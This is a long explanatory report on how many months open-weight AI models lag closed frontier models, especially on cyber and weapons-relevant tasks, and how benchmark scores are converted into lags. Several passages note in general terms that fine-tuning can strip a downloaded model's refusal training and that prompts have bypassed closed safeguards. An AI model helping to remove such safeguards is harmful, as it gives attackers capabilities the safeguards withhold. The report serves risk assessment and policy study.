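# How far open-weight AI models lag behind frontier models on weapons-relevant tasks

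## What are open-weight models, and why does their lag matter for weapons-relevant tasks?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service or through hosts the developer has licensed. ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models. Closed models have mostly had the best scores on broad tests of ability, and the lag is the delay, mostly some months, before open-weight models reach the same scores.

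The lag is a commercial concern for most purposes, but it also affects security when the tasks are weapons-relevant. Evaluators choose these test tasks because skill at them could help someone attack computer systems or make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon.

### What the weights are, and what a download allows

A language model consists of a fairly short program and an enormous list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its examples well, and they store what it learns about subjects such as organic chemistry or Python. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Once a model is trained, copying its weights costs almost nothing.

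People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires. The missing information makes little difference for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model.

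A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can log and filter exchanges, ban accounts, fix weaknesses quickly, or switch the model off. Someone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, where the developer can do none of this. According to the explainer *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, if a person plans a biological attack with a model running on their own machine, there is typically no way for anyone to know.

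Anyone with the weights can also change the model. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose, to improve it in a specialty or stop it from refusing requests. They can also shrink it to fit cheaper hardware and share the altered copy. Licences often permit all this. The licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, allows modification and redistribution and sets conditions only for large businesses, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. When the French developer Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model, it warned that the protections on its own servers do not automatically come with the download, according to the Russian news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, does come with the download,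 but anyone with the weights can often undo it easily.

The contrast with closed models is not absolute. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that some closed developers offer fine-tuning as a service, which can also override a model's guardrails, although a closed developer who notices this can intervene.

A model that can be downloaded may still be too large to run at home. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fill about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report. Both sizes far exceed the memory of a consumer graphics card, so a person who wants to run the model privately has to own or rent much larger hardware, or settle for a smaller and weaker model. Expertise is less of a barrier. Tse and colleagues sort potential users into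 four tiers, from ordinary users up to groups with resources like a developer's own, and observe that the bottom tier does not need the skills of the top, because one competent team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everybody else. Each person who wants to run that version privately still needs the hardware.

### Why nobody can take a release back

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers publish their weights, can delete the copies they hold, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers. But deletion does not remove copies that people have already saved or uploaded elsewhere. The provider of a closed model can also fix a flaw for all users at once, whereas people who have downloaded an open model must choose to install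 the fix, and those who prefer the flawed version will not.

This makes the tests before release especially important. If someone finds a year later that a little extra training brings out a dangerous ability the developer missed, the model is already public. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get it to do, and to set their capability thresholds (the levels of dangerous ability at which stronger precautions apply) lower than they would for a closed model. Some of these writers work for Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models, so the advice would apply to their employer too.

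Developers can give themselves time to reconsider by offering a model through their own service before releasing its weights. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then opened access through its own service, and published the weights last. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its service on 23 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November, so for twelve days it could still have decided to withhold them.

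### What open weights are good for

Open-weight models have large benefits, some of which closed models cannot provide. A hospital or ministry can run an open-weight model on its own premises without sending data to anyone. A business can build on a model that no supplier will alter or retire. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, cites a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal.

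Open-weight models also attract users because they can cost less to run, and attackers pay the same low prices. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's evaluator of advanced models, compared prices in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). One long test run cost AISI roughly $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, both closed models. At advertised prices, the same amount of text would cost about $46 on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

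Safety research also depends on open weights, because some studies of how models work internally, and part of AISI's own research, require direct access to the parameters. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that open weights allow more open research and testing, but they find little work so far on safety tools made for such models.

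The argument that open weights help defenders is more contested. Tse and colleagues argue that defenders who can inspect and adapt a model on their own systems will find weaknesses and respond to incidents faster, without depending on a handful of suppliers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, doubts this, because an attacker needs only one working exploit while a defender has to cover every way in, and because defenders cannot yet fully trust AI tools inside the systems that most need protection. Both positions are plausible, and which is right depends partly on timing, because a defender who gets a capability months before the attacker is much better placed than one who gets it on the same day.

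According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and to act as capabilities grew. Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. Determining whether a given model meets that condition is difficult and requires measurement.

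### Who publishes open weights in 2026

Most of the prominent open-weight developers are Chinese.

- Z.ai, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models.
- Moonshot AI, of Beijing, makes the Kimi models.
- DeepSeek drew wide attention with its R1 model in January 2025 and has since published V4-Pro and V4.1 Flash.
- Xiaomi, best known for its phones, publishes the MiMo models.
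- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, publishes the Qwen models.
- Mistral, the main European developer, publishes Large 4, which has a trillion parameters.
- Meta, the American owner of Facebook, made its name in open weights with the Llama models.

Amazon unveiled Ergo on 1 December 2026, and UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* describes it as the company's first open-weight model.

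The closed models come from three American companies: Anthropic (the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4 Argon). The frontier is the best score that any model has reached on a given measure by a given date. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 held the frontier on the general index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro was then the highest-scoring open-weight model on that index, and Ergo was the highest-scoring American open-weight model.

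### Uplift and mass-casualty attacks

A high score on a weapons-relevant task does not tell anyone how much a model helps. The word for that is uplift: how much more a person achieves with a model than with the tools available without it. An uplift study measures it directly. Researchers give one group of people the model, give a comparable group only the internet, set both the same task and compare. If 10 of 50 people succeeded with the internet alone and 18 of 50 with the model, the uplift would be 16 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.)

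Analysts of open release ask about "marginal risk", the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. By this measure, an open-weight model that only repeats what people can easily get elsewhere adds little risk. The result depends on which models are included in the baseline. Including a closed model that refuses dangerous requests assumes that its safeguards have already failed, because an attacker cannot get its help with those requests while the refusals work. Bengio and colleagues also point out that several releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk but together add a great deal.

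A mass-casualty attack is a deliberate attack that kills or injures a very large number of people, though there is no single agreed threshold. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are the usual concern because all of them could cause harm on that scale. A cyberattack can qualify if it disables something that lives depend on, but most cyberattacks do not, and a model's ability to break into a simulated office network does not show that it can help kill anyone. Weapons-relevant tasks therefore include many that are not steps toward mass casualties.

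### Three kinds of help, and the tests for each

The simplest thing a model can supply is knowledge, meaning facts and written instructions. Much of it is already on the internet, but a model can find it, combine it and explain it to a beginner faster than a search would. Evaluators test knowledge with sets of questions that have fixed answers. A computer can mark the answers, so evaluators can test any new model within days, which makes the lag easiest to calculate for knowledge. However, knowledge scores are the weakest evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon, because many people know how something works but cannot make it.

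Help with planning and troubleshooting comes closer to the real difficulty. The model fits its advice to one person's circumstances, orders the steps and works out why the last attempt failed. Specialists usually learn these skills through lab work, and Bengio and colleagues find that models can now supply some of this knowledge. Researchers can test for it with questions that practitioners write about procedures going wrong, or with expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model and judge how useful its answers would be to an attacker. Uplift studies are the most direct test because they record what people do, not just what the model writes. Laws and treaties bar researchers from asking participants to make a weapon, so they use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Uplift studies are also expensive and rare, and newer models surpass the tested ones soon after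 the results appear.

In autonomous execution, the model does the work itself, as an agent that operates software tools with little or no supervision. Cyberattack is the natural place to test this because it takes place entirely on computers. AISI uses narrow tasks to test specific skills, such as finding a flaw in a program. It also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to plan and carry out a long attack and is scored on the number of steps it completes. Biology has no close equivalent. Agents can already run biological design software and some laboratory equipment, but a person still has to obtain the materials and do most of the physical work.

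### Why the lag is worth measuring

Developers of closed models already treat some of them as dangerous. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra safeguards because of concern about biological and chemical weapons, though OpenAI and Anthropic said they could not tell from their tests whether the danger was real. In 2026 Anthropic held its Mythos model back from the general public because of its cyberattack abilities. Precautions like these cover only the developer's own model. They stop working once an open-weight model offers the same ability, because people turned away by the closed service can download that model instead.

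A closed developer's safeguard therefore delays attackers' access to a capability by roughly the length of the lag. The delay may be shorter because researchers have bypassed such safeguards with prompts, and because thieves could steal a closed model's weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. It may be somewhat longer where the open-weight model is too large for most attackers to run. AISI describes the interval as time for defenders to prepare.

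Figures published in the second half of 2026 put the lag at roughly two to seven months, while estimates from 2025 ran as high as a year. These figures come from general benchmarks and cyberattack tests, and the lag on other dangerous capabilities, such as those in biology, may differ. AISI warns that its cyber results support no inference about other capabilities. The gap can vary even within one model. In the benchmark table that IT之家 printed with the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model scores 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of working at a computer's command line, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. On ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, it scores 20.7 against 34.5. Part of that gap may be deliberate, since Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training to limit misuse. Other developers may not do the same, and a model's lag in cybersecurity can't be used to estimate its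 lag in virology.

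## How is a difference in test scores turned into months?

Score gaps are measured in points, and a point on one test is not equivalent to a point on another. Kimi K3.1 Pro is close behind Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and much further behind on ExploitGym, but defenders can't tell from either gap how much time they have to prepare. Evaluators therefore convert scores into dates by asking how long ago the best closed model was only as good as the best open-weight model is now.

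### The basic calculation

An evaluator gives the same test to closed and open-weight models, then puts the closed models in order of release and keeps only those that beat every earlier one. Plotted over time, their scores form the closed frontier, a line that rises only when a better model comes out. For each open-weight model, the evaluator finds the first closed model that scored at least as high. The lag is the time from that closed model's release to the open-weight model's release.

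yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as gap = D − T, where D is the open-weight model's release date and T is the earliest date on which a closed model reached the same score. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, so its lag was 3.4 months. But Claude Fable 5, a closed model, already stood at 60. The 3.4 months measure the distance to GPT-5.4, and nobody could yet calculate a lag for Claude Fable 5, because no open-weight model had matched it.

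### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator gives five models the same 100 tasks, with five attempts at each task. Each model's average score is the share of its 500 attempts that succeed. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Release date | Average score | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed A | 1 January 2026 | 40% | 60 | 20 |
| Closed B | 1 May 2026 | 55% | 70 | 38 |
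| Open P | 1 June 2026 | 40% | 60 | 10 |
| Closed C | 1 September 2026 | 70% | 80 | 58 |
| Open Q | 1 December 2026 | 55% | 80 | 20 |

P matches the average score of A, which came out five months earlier, and Q matches that of B, which came out seven months earlier. The score gap on 1 December is 15 points (C's 70 minus Q's 55). No open-weight model has matched C yet, so the lag behind C is at least the three months since its release, but it could end up being four months or two years.

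Because of the staircase, a small change in score can change the result by months. If Q had scored 56 instead of 55, the earliest closed model to score at least as high would have been C, and yaroslavvb's formula would have given three months instead of seven. Q would still have been 14 points below C.

A stricter rule counts only the scores that the open-weight model has equalled or beaten. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), applies this rule using score thresholds, set 5 percentage points apart on most of the tests. It measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's closed o1-preview model, released on 12 September 2024, crossed several thresholds that DeepSeek's open-weight R1 crossed on 20 January 2025, a lag of about 4.3 months. Under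 this rule, Q's lag is seven months whether it scores 55 or 56.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates the lag differently. For each day in a period, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. In the example, B was the frontier model until C came out, so on 1 December Epoch would count from the end of August and get a lag of three months, ignoring statistical uncertainty. The lag then grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model arrives. Epoch publishes the average over the period.

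B came out seven months ago, and C overtook it three months ago. Both figures are correct, but only the seven months are a lag in the sense of the delay between a closed model's release and its open-weight match. Readers comparing two published lags should check which interval the evaluators counted.

### What counts as a match

The lag depends on which score is compared. Q is seven months behind on average score, the measure used so far. If we count tasks solved at least once, Q matches C, with 80 each, and the lag is three months. If we count only tasks solved every time, Q matches only A, with 20 each, and the lag is eleven months.

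Which column matters depends on the consequences of failure. Someone who can try again easily and unnoticed needs only one success, but if failed attempts would waste scarce materials or alert a defender, the model has to be right nearly every time.

Reliability also matters more in long tasks. One of AISI's cyber ranges has 32 sequential steps. If a model had a 90% chance of completing each step, independent of the others and with no retries, it would finish all 32 in about 3% of runs. With a 99% chance per step, it would finish in about 72%. Two models with similar success rates on single steps can therefore have very different success rates on the whole attack.

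On narrow tasks, AISI compares average success over five attempts. On the cyber range, it compares the average number of steps over ten runs and shows some models' best attempts separately. Its price comparison for narrow tasks counts only tasks that both models solved every time. The published lags are based mainly on the averages, so they do not measure how far open-weight models lag in their best runs or in consistency.

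### Looking backward and looking forward

All the lags calculated so far are measured backward, from an open-weight model to the closed model it has matched. When a powerful closed model comes out, defenders would rather know how long it will take an open-weight model to match it, but nobody can measure this forward-looking lag until the match happens.

People can extrapolate when an open-weight model will match C, but the date depends on what they hold constant. If C's lag is the same as B's, that will happen seven months after C's release, on 1 April 2027. If open-weight models instead keep gaining points at their pace between P and Q (15 points in six months), it will happen on 1 June 2027, a lag of nine months. The second date is later because the closed models in the example are improving faster than the open ones. AISI similarly cautions that its own cyber result is "not predictive"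 of whether open-weight models will reproduce the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Closed models that no open-weight model has matched yet also distort the average lag. On 1 December 2026, the known lags are five months for A and seven for B, an average of six. Suppose an open-weight model matches C on 1 August 2027, after eleven months. The average over all three is then about 7.7 months, so the December figure was too low. Averaging only the known lags biases the result downward, because a recent closed model is included only if an open-weight model matched it quickly.

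Entering C at its current three months would make the average less accurate by lowering it to five months. Statisticians who study survival times have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and their methods can treat C's lag as "three months or more". *How far behind are open models* instead assigns each lag to the release date of the open-weight model that ended it. The average for 2026 then covers the gaps that open-weight models closed that year, and readers can compare it fairly with the same figure for 2024, but it doesn't show how long the gaps that are still open will last.

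### Putting many tests on one scale

A single test rarely lasts long enough to show a trend, and evaluators seldom run every model on every test, so they need a way to compare models that took different tests. School examiners already used a statistical method for this, called item response theory. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers, and places both on one scale. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applies a version of the method to AI systems, in which a system of ability 4 has an even chance of solving a task of difficulty 4.

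Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the idea to whole benchmarks. Their formula is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

- score(m, b) is the score of model m on benchmark b, between 0 and 1.
- C_m is the capability of the model.
- D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark.
- α_b is the slope of the benchmark, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
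- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

When capability equals difficulty, the bracket is zero and the score is 50%. A much more capable model scores close to 100%, and a much less capable one close to 0%.

Evaluators know only the scores, so they have to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and had a computer adjust the estimates until the formula reproduced the scores as closely as possible. Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through other models that were tested on benchmarks from both sets. To make these links strong enough, Ho and colleagues dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

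The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty would change none of the predicted scores. To set the scale's zero and unit, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which correspond to expected WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

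The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score, grew out of this work. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It refits the whole index as new results come in, so an older model's score, and any past lag calculated from it, can change even if nobody retests that model.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's evaluator, uses a simpler formula. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ). There is no slope, and the difficulty belongs to a single task, not a whole benchmark. CAISI then reports capability on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and for two models:

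odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400)

A lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 10, and a lead of 200 points multiplies them by about 3.2. If the weaker model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher solves it 91% of the time (10 to 1). If the weaker model solves it only 10% of the time, the stronger one solves it 53% of the time. CAISI's points and ECI points are different units, so a gap on one scale can't be compared with a gap on the other.

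Once each model has a single score, the evaluator can draw the staircase and subtract dates as before, or divide the gap between two scores by the speed at which the frontier score rises. Ho and colleagues estimate that speed at about 0.55 units a year. They note that the ten most capable models sat within about 0.2 units of one another, which suggests a spread of a few months. The second method works only while the speed is steady, and Ho and colleagues found that it rose around April 2024, from 0.352 units a year to 0.689. The same 0.2-unit gap equals almost seven months at the slower speed and three and a half months at the faster one.

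The method assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues admit is not strictly true. In their data, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming test than its capability value predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test with images. CAISI fits cyber tasks separately from its overall scale. It found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was similar overall to a closed model from December 2025, but similar on cyber tasks to one from February 2026.

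Fitted capability also differs from an average score. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations measure, treats them as two easily confused theories of capability. Two models may match on one measure and differ on the other, because the fitted value accounts for how hard the tests were. The estimated lag depends on the choice of index too. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* repeats the lag calculation with the ECI instead of the Artificial Analysis index and gets a noticeably different curve.

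### When a test is too easy or too hard

The S-shaped curve also explains why tests become saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum and the test can no longer separate them. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model one unit better scores 73%. If both models are four units more capable, they score 98.2% and 99.3%. The second model is still one unit better, but the difference in scores has shrunk from 23 points to about one, which is hard to distinguish from random variation.

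A saturated test makes the lag look shorter than it is. On the Stanford Math Tournament problems in CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and the closed Mythos Preview scored 95.0%. Anyone who calculated the lag from that test alone would conclude that GLM-5.2 had caught up. But on PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%.

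Tests that are too hard also fail to separate models, because every model scores near zero and their order depends on luck. In yaroslavvb's data, the small model Solar Mini appeared to lead all open-weight models in early 2024, ahead of much stronger ones, because the index uses tests meant for the models of 2026. yaroslavvb excluded Solar Mini by hand.

Mixing easy and hard questions widens a test's useful range, but *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that it also makes the results noisier, because spreading a fixed number of questions over many levels of difficulty leaves few at each level. Item response theory helps by combining easy tests with hard ones, but it cannot recover a difference that none of the tests detected.

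### Other choices that move the result

The measured lag depends on which release date is used, since a model may have several. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, and Epoch's data table lists both dates. Counting from the announcement adds nearly four months to the lag of any open-weight model that matched o3. A developer of open-weight models may also offer a model through its own service before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the concern is misuse of a downloaded model, the relevant date is when the weights were published, because the service's safeguards still apply until then. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 only after Moonshot had published its weights.

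Open and closed developers also finish models some time before releasing them. If a closed developer holds back a finished model for three months, the measured lag shrinks by three months, even though no open-weight model has improved. Epoch warns that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, which makes its estimate more likely to be too low than too high. A fair comparison of technical progress would use completion dates, but developers rarely publish them.

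Statistical uncertainty can matter as much as the dates. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, an ECI of 151.6 (range 148.4 to 159.3). It gives GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, 153.7 (range 150.9 to 161.2). The ranges overlap, so the lag depends on what counts as a match. Epoch randomly resamples its benchmark scores many times, refits the index each time, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. This rule is lenient, since a model that is probably worse can still count as a match. It gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. The average rose to six months when Epoch required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher.

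Luck affects threshold methods as well. The first model to cross a threshold is often one that happened to score above its true level. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to cross early by luck, and *How far behind are open models* acknowledges that this could make the lag look longer. Test settings also affect scores. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt format recommended by Z.ai, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it.

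Developers can also train toward the tests, deliberately or by letting published questions get into the training data, which raises a model's score above what its ability on new problems would justify. Epoch sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, which would make the measured lag too short. *How far behind are open models* puts open-weight models roughly 8–10 months behind on eight private tests, whose questions are mostly unpublished, and roughly 4–6 months behind on nine public ones.

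Some of that difference may have other causes. To keep questions private, evaluators often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores without anyone noticing. Some of the private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and closed models may have gained from such exposure. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores.

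## How far behind are open-weight models in general capability?

Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models roughly three to ten months behind the best closed models in general capability, and most estimates fall between four and eight months. Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests and the rule for deciding when one model has matched another.

### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI has measured the lag several times. Its first estimate, in a 2024 report, was about a year. For example, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched OpenAI's GPT-4 in July 2024, about 16 months after GPT-4's release.

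In October 2025 Epoch AI used the ECI to estimate a much shorter average lag of 3 months. The unrounded figure was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 ECI points, with an interval of 0 to 14. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up once its score was no longer statistically significantly different from the closed model's. DeepSeek-V2 therefore counts as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

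The drop from a year to three months doesn't mean that open-weight developers became four times faster. The October average starts in January 2023, so it covers much of the same period as the 2024 report, but it uses a different measure. On the ECI, Llama 3.1 405B surpassed GPT-4 and was about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model and only a month old. By that measure, the lag had almost vanished in the summer of 2024. It grew again in September, when OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

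In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag from 1 January to 28 May at four months, with a score gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). Epoch describes the lag as slightly larger than the October estimate. The two estimates don't establish that the lag grew, because the one-month difference is well within October's margin of error, and the October estimate averages over levels of capability while the May estimate averages over days.

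Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its work on the subject, included no newer estimate for general capability as of late November 2026. Epoch had published longer lags for two narrower abilities. Open-weight models trailed by 6–7 months on its cyber index and by about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning, in which models answer questions about 60 photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score on that test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

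All these figures describe the best open-weight models, most of which are too large to run on a home computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card lagged the frontier by a year or less.

### Why 8 points is more than four months

Epoch's two figures for early 2026 seem to contradict each other. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, and another of its analyses gives about 15. At those speeds:

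- 8 points ÷ 14 points a year = 0.57 years, or 6.9 months
- 8 points ÷ 15 points a year = 0.53 years, or 6.4 months

So a gap of 8 points should mean a lag of six to seven months, not four. Epoch's interval of 7 to 11 points gives a range of about 5.6 to 9.4 months. Epoch also compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

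Most of the discrepancy probably comes from Epoch's lenient 5% rule for a match, described in the previous section. This inference is fairly safe because Epoch's stricter rule gives a lag of six months, which makes the two figures almost equal.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, illustrates the rule. Its central estimate of 151.6 lies between those of GPT-5 (150.0, from August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, from November 2025). By central estimates, the frontier had passed Kimi K2.6's level at least five months before the model's release. But its score is so uncertain that it may well outscore some later closed models in one refit out of twenty, and each such result would shorten the lag.

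The remaining difference of up to a month may arise because the frontier advances in steps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the nearest closed model is always a little better or worse than the open-weight one, so comparing the two understates or overstates the lag. scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines, and dividing points by a yearly rate is a simple version of that.

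Six months is the better central estimate from Epoch's data. The more cautious four-month figure is the age of the newest closed model that open-weight models might plausibly have equalled. Defenders who want to avoid underestimating open-weight models have some reason to use it.

Frontier models began improving faster in 2024, a change Epoch AI also found with the ECI. As a result, a six-month lag in 2026 is a gap of almost twice as many points as a six-month lag in 2023.

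### CAISI's tests

CAISI, the US government's evaluator, has found somewhat longer lags. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April, was about eight months behind the frontier and performed about as well as GPT-5. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

CAISI had committed to its set of nine tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. These are the shares of tasks solved on six of them:

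| Test | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (private) | Software | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |

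On the first three tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to Opus 4.6 or ahead of it, much as DeepSeek claimed. On the last three, it is 14 to 17 percentage points behind, though CAISI estimated its cybersecurity score from a subset of the tasks. On CAISI's combined scale, V4 Pro scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999, and GPT-5.5, which came out one day before V4 Pro, scores 1,260. By the formula in the previous section, Opus 4.6's odds of solving a given task are about three times V4 Pro's, and GPT-5.5's are about 14 times V4 Pro's.

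Two months later, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from June 2026, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. The results on individual tests give little support for the idea that open-weight models had gained two months on the frontier. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.8%, and the two models were within about two points of each other on science, mathematics and SWE-Bench Verified. GLM-5.2's clearest advantage was in cybersecurity. CAISI had also changed the tests. Its July assessment left out ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had done badly, and this may explain part of the apparent gain.

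Z.ai, like DeepSeek, rated its own model more highly than CAISI did. It placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

CAISI compares American models with Chinese models, not closed models with open-weight ones. In the first half of 2026 this made little difference, because the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. The distinction will matter more if American companies publish strong open-weight models.

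### Why private tests show a longer lag

CAISI's results fit the analysis of 17 benchmarks described in the previous section, which put the lag at 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 months on public ones. If the private figure is right, public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. The analysis uses about 110 score thresholds that open-weight models eventually crossed. The lag on both kinds of test was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards. The two sets of benchmarks don't overlap, so the pattern is less likely to be due to a few unusual tests.

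One explanation, which Epoch AI considers plausible, is that developers of open-weight models train harder for the well-known tests. Even without leaked questions, a developer can train a model on practice exercises that closely resemble a public test's tasks, as Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. The CTF-Archive result in CAISI's table is consistent with this explanation. That test is public, but DeepSeek had not reported a score on it, and V4 Pro did about as badly there as on the private tests. A model's score may therefore depend more on whether its developer was aiming at the test than on whether the questions are secret.

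Faulty set-ups at outside hosting companies, mentioned in the previous section, may make the measured lag longer than the real one, especially on private tests. Closed models don't go through these companies, so the errors affect only open-weight models. This risk applies to at least three of the eight private tests in the 17-benchmark analysis, including Epoch's FrontierMath.

Hosting cannot be the whole explanation, though, because CAISI ran both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and both still fell far behind on PortBench. CAISI's figures may still understate what someone could get out of the weights. CAISI ran all the models' agent tasks with the same general-purpose software, which makes the comparison fair, but a model might do better with tools that its developer had built for it.

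The difficulty of the tests probably contributes too. Several of the public tests are nearly saturated, while PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 still separate the models clearly. Closed developers may have seen some of the semi-private ARC tasks, as well as part of FrontierMath. The ARC organisers have to send those tasks to the developers' services to test closed models, and this exposure may also make the lag look longer.

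None of these corrections seems large enough to bring the private figure down to the public one. An attacker's project would mostly be unfamiliar work, for which a lag of six to ten months is more believable than three or four. The 17-benchmark analysis suggests that the lag on real work is even longer, because large closed developers have more business customers to learn from, but it labels this as speculation.

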